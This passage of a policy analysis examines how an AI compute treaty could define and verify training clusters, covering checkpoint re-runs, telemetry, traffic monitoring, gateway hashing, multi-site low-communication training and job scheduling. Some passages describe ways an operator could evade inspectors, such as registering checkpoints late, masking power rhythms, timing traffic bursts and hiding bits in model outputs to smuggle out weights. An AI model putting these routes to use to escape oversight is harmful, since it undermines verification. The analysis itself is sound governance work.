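Operators regularly save checkpoints, which record a model's state during training, so that they can resume after a failure. MAST's workloads do this, and Singularity can save a job's memory and its exact position in the program without the user's help. Inspectors can use checkpoints to test an operator's declarations. They choose two successive checkpoints and ask for the data and settings used between them. A computer that both sides accept starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the later one. If a run has 1,000 of these intervals, repeating ten takes about 1% of the original computation.

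The comparison is harder if the same calculation gives slightly different results each time. This can happen because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite recent work in which inference gave bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, the software and the number of requests handled together stayed the same. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes results repeatable in a large production model. Training on thousands of chips leaves more room for small differences, so inspectors would probably have to agree on a tolerance.

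A successful re-run shows that the declared steps turn one checkpoint into the next, but not which chips carried them out. The time between checkpoints can help inspectors estimate how many chips were used. Suppose an operator declares 6,000 H100s and registers the hashes of two checkpoints an hour apart. Inspectors repeat the interval on 1,000 H100s, which takes ten hours. The work therefore takes about 10,000 H100-hours, and finishing it in one hour would require about 4,000 more H100s than the operator declared, unless its software is much more efficient than the inspectors'. An operator could conceal the extra chips by registering the checkpoints late, as if only the declared chips had done the work, but it would then have to hide the finished model until the date the false schedule gave for its completion.

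Inspectors can also detect joint use directly by comparing checkpoints from different machines. In ordinary training, all copies of the model have the same parameters after each step, and these change as training continues. Inspectors could ask randomly chosen nodes for hashes of the same part of the model, then repeat the request an hour later. If the hashes match across nodes both times but have changed between requests, the nodes are very probably part of one run. Hashes also match across copies that only answer users, but those normally stay the same from hour to hour.

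All these checks apply to work that the operator has admitted. An undeclared run has no checkpoint on the inspectors' list, so the declared jobs must also account for nearly all of the chips' time. How complete that account must be follows from the treaty's limits. MAST keeps 98% of its GPUs allocated, which is high for a large fleet. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the other 2% would be 200 chips. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, their capacity would be

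200 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^16 operations per second

If all 200 chips were free to work together, they could reach the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 28 hours and its ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 117 days, so normal idle time at a large site is enough to hide a forbidden run.

### Power and chip telemetry

Chips constantly report their power draw, temperature and load. Operators use this telemetry to find faults, and an inspector's software could use it to classify work as training, inference or something else. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention this as an alternative to measuring network traffic, and note that inspectors can use both together.

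Classification alone doesn't establish joint use, because fifty small training runs may look like one large run. The timing of the power draw is better evidence. In ordinary training, the chips have to combine their gradients before they can go on, so their power draw tends to fall and rise together. If the power draw in two halls dips at the same moments for a whole day, the halls are probably working on one job, because the dips from two separate jobs with similar step lengths would gradually fall out of sync.

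Inspectors need frequent measurements to see this rhythm. The network monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built takes a reading every 15 seconds, which would be too slow for recording the power use of training steps that last ten seconds. An operator can also disguise the rhythm by running pointless calculations on waiting chips, though this uses extra electricity. If the readings come from the operator's own software, the operator can falsify them. Meters on the power lines to each rack would be harder to manipulate, but they measure the combined load of many chips, so a small job may be undetectable in the total. Telemetry therefore seems better suited to choosing which chips to examine than to proving what they were doing.

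### Measuring traffic between nodes

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data, and inspectors can measure the amount of data without reading its content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic with a working prototype, published in July 2026. It ran on two rented nodes with two A100s each. A small program on each node counted the bytes and packets passing between the nodes and sent the totals to a database. The system was set to raise an alarm when traffic exceeded 1 megabyte per second or totaled more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

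For training, the two researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 400 steps and trained a smaller model of a different type. For inference, they had other models write text and generate images and short videos. Their figures of about 1 GB/s for training and 10 kB/s for inference are five-minute averages. Elsewhere they give 2 to 3 GB/s for training, but that difference is small compared with the roughly 100,000-fold gap between training and inference. Training methods that need less communication narrow this gap.

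Images came closest to causing a false alarm, with bursts of about 700 kB/s. That rate is below the first threshold, but a full hour of it would total 2.5 gigabytes and exceed the second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit. The researchers suggest allowing for rare bursts, and point out that loading sends data in one direction while training sends it in both.

They describe the prototype as "trivially spoofable", because the inspected party would run the monitor on its own machines. It also covered only the main network connection and the links inside each node, so it would have missed data sent over a management network. It took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could time short bursts to fall between readings, although the hourly total would still reveal large amounts. The researchers did not test it on reinforcement learning or on the mix of experiments that occupies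 many chips at a real developer. They think the basic approach is promising but the present version is not ready for use.

The experiment also doesn't address how to tell which nodes are running the same job, which matters for a definition. With two nodes, it is obvious which machines are exchanging data. In a hall with 1,250 nodes, the total traffic for each node might show that all of them are training, but not whether they are training one model or fifty. The monitor would have to record traffic between every pair of nodes. Inspectors could then group the nodes with the same procedure as in the network test, using measured traffic instead of cable capacity. Storage servers would need separate treatment, since half the data centre may exchange data with them for unrelated reasons.

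### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out

Cankaya and colleagues published a more ambitious proposal in June 2026. They want to record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an operator cannot secretly send out the results of undeclared work. Their design works as follows:

1. Every line between the chips and the outside world passes through a "Secure Gateway Device".
2. The device overwrites details that the operator could use for hidden messages, such as freely chosen connection numbers. Both sides help to generate the random replacements.
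3. It releases the data on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send signals by varying the pauses.
4. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The operator brings the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check the hashes and repeat the declared work without showing the data to the inspectors.

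Neither side has to trust the other's processors. With optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without any electronics, the operator can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes on the way.

Inspectors would not have to examine every record. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors choose *k* at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

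1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a chance of 96%, however many records there are in total.

Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the necessary parts exist, since stock exchanges and armed forces already use similar equipment at such speeds. They also estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens per second. At 200 bytes per token, it would send out 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and simple compression would greatly reduce it.

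The most serious weakness they identify is that an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Even after a re-run, small unavoidable differences could conceal about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that adds up to about 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Perfectly repeatable calculations would close this channel. The design also assumes no other connection exists, although a hidden radio transmitter or signals on the power line could provide one. The proposal does not cover physical searches for such channels or the method for repeating the work.

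The device is also limited for the workload test because it sits at the edge of the data centre. It cannot show which chips inside are working together, or reveal a secret run whose results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover the internal network in later work.

The design could do more to show that *different* sites are training a model together, although it was not developed for that. Updates that pass between two data centres would have to go through the gateways at both. If the two devices divided the data into the same blocks, and nobody re-encrypted it on the way, the same block would produce the same hash at each end. Inspectors could then prove that the sites had exchanged data without reading it. However, the storage estimate would need to be revised, because it is based on a data centre that handles user requests. Exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradient of 1.34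 terabytes every ten seconds would produce 134 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than three times the traffic in the estimate.

### Access and readiness

The workload test follows the purpose of the treaty more closely than the place or network test. Under it, the 160 H100s would count as one cluster if they were spread across ten towns but trained one model, while chips belonging to three unrelated firms in the same building would not. But showing that chips are used jointly requires evidence from the work itself, which inspectors don't need in order to count chips.

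| Evidence | What the operator has to make available | Readiness in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Size, timing and owner of every job | In daily use, but under the operator's control |
| Checkpoints and re-running | The model, its training data and the training software, in a secure facility | Operators already save checkpoints; the facility and a tolerance for differences are still missing |
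| Power and chip telemetry | Load of each chip or rack over time | Easy to collect, but weak proof of joint use |
| Traffic between nodes | Amount of data exchanged by each pair of nodes | Software prototype on two nodes |
| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Hashes at first, and selected original data later | Design and estimates, with no device |

A model's parameters and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a defence ministry may not want to reveal even when its large jobs start. Hashes reduce how much must be disclosed, because the operator keeps most of the material unless inspectors ask for it. Inspectors should begin with logs and traffic totals, then request a re-run for a random sample and for anything inconsistent. The random sample is necessary because a careful cheat would make all the records consistent.

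Collection also has to be continuous. With 8-bit numbers, the 160 H100s could complete a banned run in 73 days, so an inspector who came every three months and checked only what was running that day might miss it.

With the methods of 2026, inspectors are much more likely to be able to prove that chips work together than that they do not. Matching parameters on two nodes, or a steady exchange of gradients between them, would be strong evidence of a single run. Failing to find such evidence means little while the operator controls the monitoring software. If an operator denies that two halls work together, inspectors may be unable to disprove it for years, until they have meters, gateways and a re-run facility that the operator cannot manipulate.

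## Training spread over several sites

The three tests give the most divergent results when one model trains at several sites at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. The methods are largely the same, but a treaty can hold one organisation responsible for a distributed run, whereas a decentralised run may have dozens of participants in different countries.

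### Exchanging updates at every step

In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites combine their gradients over a long-distance line after every step, as nodes do within one data centre. The operator can still divide the model among chips within each site in ways that need much faster links, because that traffic stays on site. Apart from small rounding differences, the result is the same as if all the chips were at one site.

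The long-distance line has to be very fast. DeepSeek-R1's gradient is about 1.34 terabytes, and a line of 800 Gbit/s carries 0.1 terabytes per second, so one copy takes

1.34 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 13 seconds

If the chips calculate for ten seconds and then wait for the exchange, they are idle for more than half of each step. Cutting the exchange to half a second would take about 21,500 Gbit/s, or 27 such lines. A single pair of optical fibres would be enough in the network design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, where each pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s.

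Distance between sites matters much less than bandwidth. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 1,000 kilometres add 5 milliseconds, or a two-thousandth of a ten-second training step. A maximum distance in a treaty would therefore be a poor test of whether sites can train together. The number of sites has a moderate effect on how much data each must send. If the sites pass their gradients around a ring, each sends the equivalent of one full copy of the gradients per step when there are two sites, and 1.75 copies when there are eight.

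### Exchanging updates every hundred steps

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
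3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference shows how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts again.

Step 4 also takes earlier updates into account, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies. The difference in step 3 has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send it far less often. If *S* is the time for one step, *H* the number of steps between exchanges and *E* the time for an exchange, then

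share of time spent exchanging = *E* ÷ (*H* × *S* + *E*)

If the sites exchange data once every 100 steps, the same 800 Gbit/s line is busy for 13 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of calculation, or about 1.3% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality.

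A later version spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time while the chips keep calculating. Training DeepSeek-R1 this way would need an average of about 45 Gbit/s between two sites, assuming 24 fragments, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues use, and one fragment exchanged per ten-second step. Sites can also compress what they send. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the error by 0.09%, while cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

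The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes the need for groups of chips to wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them, so a group can run slowly, drop out or rejoin without stopping the others. Groups can use different generations of chips. In one experiment, the number of groups rose from four to as many as 16 and then fell, to imitate spare capacity that is available only at certain hours. A treaty that fixed a cluster's membership on the first day of a run would miss chips added later, which is another reason to count chips at their peak number.

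Researchers still disagree about how much the method reduces model quality. According to Epoch AI, earlier research found that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as one site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss with eight groups. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% after conventional training. They tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Any loss would make limits on total computation somewhat stricter for distributed runs, because the developer would get a weaker model for the same number of operations.

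Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than other training because the chips that produce answers need only a recent copy of the model and send back text instead of gradients. More than 800 nodes took part in INTELLECT-2, a run by the start-up Prime Intellect to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes that produced answers did about 80% of the computation, four times as much as the nodes that calculated gradients.

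### What developers have done

The largest developers have published little about their multi-site runs. Kryś and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained at more than one data centre, and note that the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training data for Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. It suspects that Google used two to four buildings with 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs in total, but it bases these numbers on its own rough estimate of the model's training computation. Meta has similarly run jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings.

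Evidence for synchronous training over longer distances comes mainly from tests. Nvidia added support for training across data centres in version 25.02 of NeMo, its software for building language models. Epoch AI mentions that the company tried this in May 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, but doesn't give the number of chips or the efficiency. The Chinese tests that Liu Yunjie describes covered 2,000 kilometres at a claimed efficiency of 98%. Both results are plausible, since the delay over such distances is short, but neither shows that a developer has trained a leading model this way.

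Developers have documented low-communication runs much better:

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | Internet | Computing 94.5% of the time |
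| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | About as fast as at one site |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes over 40 days, mostly consumer GPUs | Internet | Not stated |

Google is the only large developer in this table. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on the company's website (Douillard 2026), states that the 12-billion-parameter run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same lines. The accompanying paper puts the difference at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because Google had made no effort to reserve bandwidth for the conventional run, as a large project would. The post's bandwidth figures for eight data centres, 0.84 Gbit/s for the new method and 198 Gbit/s for conventional training, come from a simulation. The most useful result for a treaty is that the real run lost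 almost no time on lines of 2–5 Gbit/s.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training of Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. An average of 17 participants contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. This shows that the method can produce a competent large model, though the comparison is with a model from 2023.

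The bandwidth figures for this run are inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. At their compression ratio of 146, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so a participant in a round of 20 has to download about 37 gigabytes. That would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Finishing in 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gbit/s. Perhaps the real connections were faster than stated, or "megabits" is a mistake for "megabytes". An inspector would have to measure the connections instead of relying on the published figure.

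Pluralis-8B went furthest in using ordinary hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that they divided the model itself among the nodes, so that no node had to hold all of it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

for the 500 billion tokens in this run. Spread over 40 days, that is about as much useful work as 15 H100s would do at half their peak 16-bit speed. Hundreds of contributors therefore achieved what two ordinary servers could do, but they still passed the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^22.

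### What companies plan and researchers project

Microsoft plans to link sites for training. Epoch AI quotes the company's aim of training "across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service) and mentions its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Microsoft intends to expand to several gigawatts.

In a study published in October 2025, Epoch AI calculated whether a developer could train one model on 10 gigawatts of power drawn from several sites. The hypothetical network would use 4,800 kilometres of fibre to join 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the data centres would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 9 million H100-equivalents.

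The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, and its sites exchange updates at every step. Epoch AI allows five seconds for each calculation and a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the network adds at most five days to a run of 100 days. The gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, and each line carries 6 × 10^15 bits per second:

(1.15 × 10^15) ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds

Fibre delay adds 0.024 seconds, which still leaves the exchange within its limit. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

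The result depends heavily on how long each training step takes. Epoch AI assumes that each step can usefully process 1.1 billion tokens, an extrapolation from published research, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If the largest useful batch were a tenth of the assumed size, the same run would need steps of half a second, and the exchange would have to finish within 0.025 seconds. The delay in the fibre would use up nearly all of that time, however much bandwidth the developer bought. Low-communication training might then be the only practical option over such distances.

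Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because a network of sites needs more permits and engineering work and has more possible faults. It thinks they will use several sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

### How the three tests count these cases

In this table, the place test uses a campus as its boundary, and the network test uses the double threshold of 25 Gbit/s in total and 0.1 Gbit/s per H100-equivalent.

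| Case | Place | Network | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 | Undecided: distances not public | Undecided: link speeds not public | One |
| Gemini 2.5 | One if the buildings share a campus | Probably one, because the buildings exchanged updates at every step | One |
| Nvidia's test over 1,000 km | Two | Undecided without the link speed | One |
| Chinese tests over 2,000 km | Several | Undecided without the link speed | One |
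| Decoupled DiLoCo | Several: four regions | Several: 2–5 Gbit/s is too slow | One |
| INTELLECT-1 | Several | Several: internet connections are too slow | One |
| Covenant-72B | Several | Several: even 4 Gbit/s is too slow | One |
| Pluralis-8B | Several: up to hundreds of addresses | Several: internet connections are too slow | One, whose size changes as nodes come and go |
| Microsoft's planned network | Several | Probably one, if its links can carry updates at every step | None until a joint run starts |
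| Epoch AI's 23-site design | 23 | One | One |

The workload column is uniform only because the developers announced what they were doing. An inspector without that information would have to identify the workload from checkpoints or traffic. The network column separates the two methods of training fairly well, because only sites that exchange updates at every step need links fast enough to make them count as one cluster. In Epoch AI's design, dividing the ring into two halves cuts two lines, which together provide about 2.6 Gbit/s per H100-equivalent, 26 times the threshold.

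The MIRI draft adds up the participants' connection speeds, so whether Covenant-72B's participants formed a cluster depends on how fast their connections were, which is uncertain. Twenty participants at 500 Mbit/s each total 10 Gbit/s, below the limit of 25 Gbit/s, but at 4 Gbit/s each they total 80 Gbit/s and form a cluster. The participants exchanged files through a commercial storage service and never connected to one another directly, so a treaty should count a path through storage as a link.

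Counting several clusters instead of one changes the treaty's coverage only if some of those clusters fall within the size limit. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design would have about 275,000 H100-equivalents, far above the old American limit of about 101,000, so its owner would have to report every site under either count. Each participant in Covenant-72B would also exceed the MIRI limit of 16, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100s. Each INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s, which is within the MIRI limit, although the nodes together had 112. Only the workload test would bring that run and Pluralis-8B under the treaty.

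Decentralised runs raise a further problem for definitions that require a single owner or operator. Baker and colleagues require single control, so the computers that trained Covenant-72B would not count as a cluster under their definition, because the participants did not belong to a common organisation. To cover such runs, a treaty has to place the duty to declare on every participant, or on the group that publishes the software and coordinates the work.

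### Do cluster rules still work?

Kryś and colleagues see distributed training as a threat to rules that rely on finding large data centres. A run on many small groups of chips is harder to detect, and one without a central operator is harder to stop, because the remaining nodes can reorganise and continue when some drop out. Ansari notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is split among cloud providers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers reports simulations by Robi Rahman in which distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without triggering monitoring, at a cost that a determined developer could bear.

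Some argue that distributed training by the largest companies remains easy to see. Epoch AI argues that governments can track a few enormous data centres or a larger number of merely large ones joined by dedicated fibre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that a few companies own most of the chips, so governments could track those companies' purchases even if the chips were spread over many sites. The argument seems right for gigawatt sites, but it depends on companies and governments letting others inspect their records.

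A second reply is that training runs over the internet are still much smaller than conventional ones. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. The internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year and the conventional ones fivefold, so at those rates the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and start-ups can gather enough chips to keep up that pace. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. One with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27.

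Distributed training is a distant concern for a treaty about the largest models, but an immediate one for a treaty with limits as low as those in the MIRI draft. A run can exceed a fixed limit without matching the leading models. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10^23. Both are far below the American reporting threshold of 10^26, but the MIRI draft would have required approval for both. A run about twice as large as Covenant-72B would cross the draft's ban at 10^24, and at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, reaching that size would take about three months.

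According to MIRI, Rahman recommends tracking chips, supporting whistleblowers and limiting the amount of unregistered hardware. These proposals do not depend on recognising a cluster. MIRI's memory limit of April 2026 follows the same approach.

Chip tracking is probably the strongest of these measures, because low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs. Kryś and colleagues make the same point in defence of export controls. If inspectors know where nearly all AI chips are, it matters less whether the chips are in one building or many. Tracking is weaker for chips sold before it began and for consumer GPUs like those that trained Pluralis-8B. Registering every gaming computer would be intrusive and would probably add little, since the combined output of the 330 nodes in that run was so small.

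Chips that count their own operations would also work regardless of location. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to put into use in sufficient numbers. The total is at least five and a half years, which is how long Epoch AI gives for training over the internet to catch up, so these chips cannot be the first safeguard.

Whistleblowers can reveal that several sites belong to one project, which chip records cannot show. A large distributed project needs people who know which sites take part, and each additional site usually means more staff, suppliers and landlords. But a technician who maintains one small site may not know that it belongs to anything larger, and an employee in a country without legal protection takes a great risk by speaking out. Tips are therefore valuable, but a treaty cannot assume that every project will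 produce one.

Inspections are most useful when combined with the other two. Inspectors cannot visit every building that might hold 16 chips, but a missing serial number or a report from an employee can lead them to the right ones. There, they can count the hardware even if the operator denies that it is part of a larger run. The right to a challenge inspection must cover sites below the size limit, since the small sites in a distributed run may not be registered. The treaty should also let inspectors visit several suspected sites at once, because a run that can continue after losing one group of chips can also continue while inspectors visit that group.

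## One set of chips shared among jobs over time

A site that takes part in a distributed training run one week may work on hundreds of unrelated jobs the next. Even a site that never trains with another seldom gives all its chips to one job for long. Under some definitions, a site's size therefore depends on the day, or even the hour, when an inspector arrives.

### How large installations spend their time

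Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe how a Japanese project used 800 H100s to adapt two language models to medicine between December 2024 and March 2025. Nobody else used the machine, but its jobs still varied enormously in size:

| Servers per job (eight H100s each) | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2–4 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5–16 | 10.3% | 22.1% |
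| 17 or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

The mix of job sizes also changed during the project. From mid-January to early March, the team regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 servers. From mid-February, it ran more and more jobs on 3 to 16 servers, probably because it had moved on to fine-tuning.

Other installations show the same imbalance. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) covers a training cluster shared by several teams. The jobs it analyses each used at least 128 GPUs, and together they took about half of the chip time spent on training language models. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two Meta research clusters with 24,000 A100s in 2023 and 2024. Over 90% of jobs there used less than one server, and together they took less than 10% of the chip time.

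The division of chips among jobs can change while jobs are running. On Meta's research clusters, a more important job could evict one that had run for at least two hours. One job with 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, which caused 548 evictions.

Operators also keep chips in reserve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first stage of training a 501-billion-parameter model on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The company used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares, which did less important work until the main job needed them. At that ratio, the racks held 6,912 chips. The stage took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. The job recovered from failures 103 times.

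Companies that serve the public have another reason to switch chips between jobs, because demand varies over the day. An operator can use most of its chips to answer users at busy hours, then train on some of them at night. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computation roughly evenly between serving users and research and development.

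Final training runs, which produce the released models, take a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in periods spanning 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final runs may account for a larger share of operations because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, an inspector who checked a random chip on a random day would probably find it doing something other than a final training run.

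### What each test counts

Suppose a campus has 60,000 H100s on one fast network. At three in the afternoon, it uses them as follows:

| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Training one large model | 15,000 |
| Twenty separate training experiments, with 1,000 chips each | 20,000 |
| Serving users | 18,000 |
| Spare, idle or under repair | 7,000 |

Under both the place and network tests, the campus is one cluster of 60,000 chips, whatever the chips are doing. Under the workload test, it contains 21 clusters, the largest of which has 15,000 chips, and the 25,000 chips that are not training anything belong to no cluster. If the treaty's size limit were 20,000 chips, the campus would exceed it under the first two tests but not under the third.

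At three in the morning, fewer people use the company's products, and the scheduler moves 10,000 of the chips that serve them to the large model. That run now has 25,000 chips and exceeds the limit until the users return. The place and network tests still count 60,000 chips. Their count is steadier and includes chips the operator could redirect to a single run overnight, but it can't distinguish this campus from one where the operator has already redirected them.

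### The same run in 90 days or 22.5

The campus could train a model on a quarter of its chips for 90 days, or on all of them for a quarter of that time. At 40% utilisation, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the two runs perform the same amount of computation:

15,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

60,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 22.5 × 86,400 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A cap of 20,000 chips per run would allow the slow version and forbid the fast one. It would limit how quickly a developer can train a model, but not how much training the model receives. The cap would still have some value, since inspectors would have three months to notice the run instead of three weeks. But a developer who kept the 15,000 chips working on the run would pass 10^26 FLOP, the former US reporting threshold, after 195 days.

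To cap a run's total computation, a treaty needs records from the first day of the run. An inspector who arrives on day 80 and finds 15,000 chips training a model cannot tell from the hardware whether they started yesterday or 79 days ago. Inspectors have even less time when the limits are low. With all 60,000 chips, the campus would reach the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in seven minutes and its ban at 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 hours.

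The calculation depends on the 40% figure, but real runs can fall well short of it. Reflection AI reports an average of 18% of peak speed, including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps kept in the final model, so the useful work was about 14% of what the chips could have done in that time. Assuming 40% would overstate the useful work almost threefold.

Drafters also have to define "utilisation", because only the percentage of peak speed that the chips reach belongs in the formula for computation. The 83% and 85% that Kokolis and colleagues report for Meta's clusters instead describe how fully the clusters were in use. In the Japanese project, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median "GPU utilisation" of 98.4%, which is not a percentage of peak speed either. Konishi and colleagues measured that separately, in benchmark training runs, and found 36 to 41%.

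### Peak, average and the counting window

A rule about the size of a run can use its peak or its average over a stated window. The choice makes a large difference to the two runs above:

| Measure | 15,000 chips for 90 days | 60,000 chips for 22.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number of chips | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Highest average over any 7 days | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Highest average over any 30 days | 15,000 | 45,000 |
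| Highest average over any 90 days | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Total computation | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The average over a short window is close to the peak. Over 90 days, the average measures total chip time, so it no longer distinguishes the two runs. A treaty meant to limit speed should therefore use the peak or an average over a few days.

A strict peak rule would cover some trivial runs. Konishi and colleagues trained a benchmark model on 768 chips for 42 minutes, which took only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. An exemption for runs shorter than an hour would be safer if it also capped their total computation, because the 60,000-chip campus can perform 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in an hour.

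Averaging windows should roll forward daily instead of following calendar quarters. With calendar quarters, the operator could start the 22.5-day run 11 days before the end of March. Each quarter would then contain about half the run and average roughly 7,500 chips. A minimum duration creates a similar gap. Baker and colleagues restrict their verification proposals to the use of thousands of chips for "multiple months". Read literally, that would exclude a three-week run on 60,000 chips.

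A limit on total computation should not have a time window. If it covered only the last 90 days, the 15,000 chips could train the same model for a year without the count exceeding 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Runs that stop and resume

Long runs rarely consist of a single job. Meta's research clusters ended every job after seven days, so a 90-day run would have needed at least 13 jobs. Kokolis and colleagues use "job run" for all the jobs that belong to one training task, and note that some have different job numbers. Each seven-day job on 15,000 H100s would perform at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. None would reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP per job, although the full 90-day run would use more than four times that amount.

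The number of chips is no better for recognising a run. A later stage of Beam's training used reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks. During that stage, Reflection AI ran the part that updates the parameters in five different configurations. It carried over the training state each time, so this was still the same run.

The count should therefore follow the model's parameters. When a job starts from a saved checkpoint, it inherits all the computation that went into that checkpoint. A treaty could put it this way:

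> A training run's computation includes all earlier computation used to produce its starting parameters, regardless of job number, chips or date.

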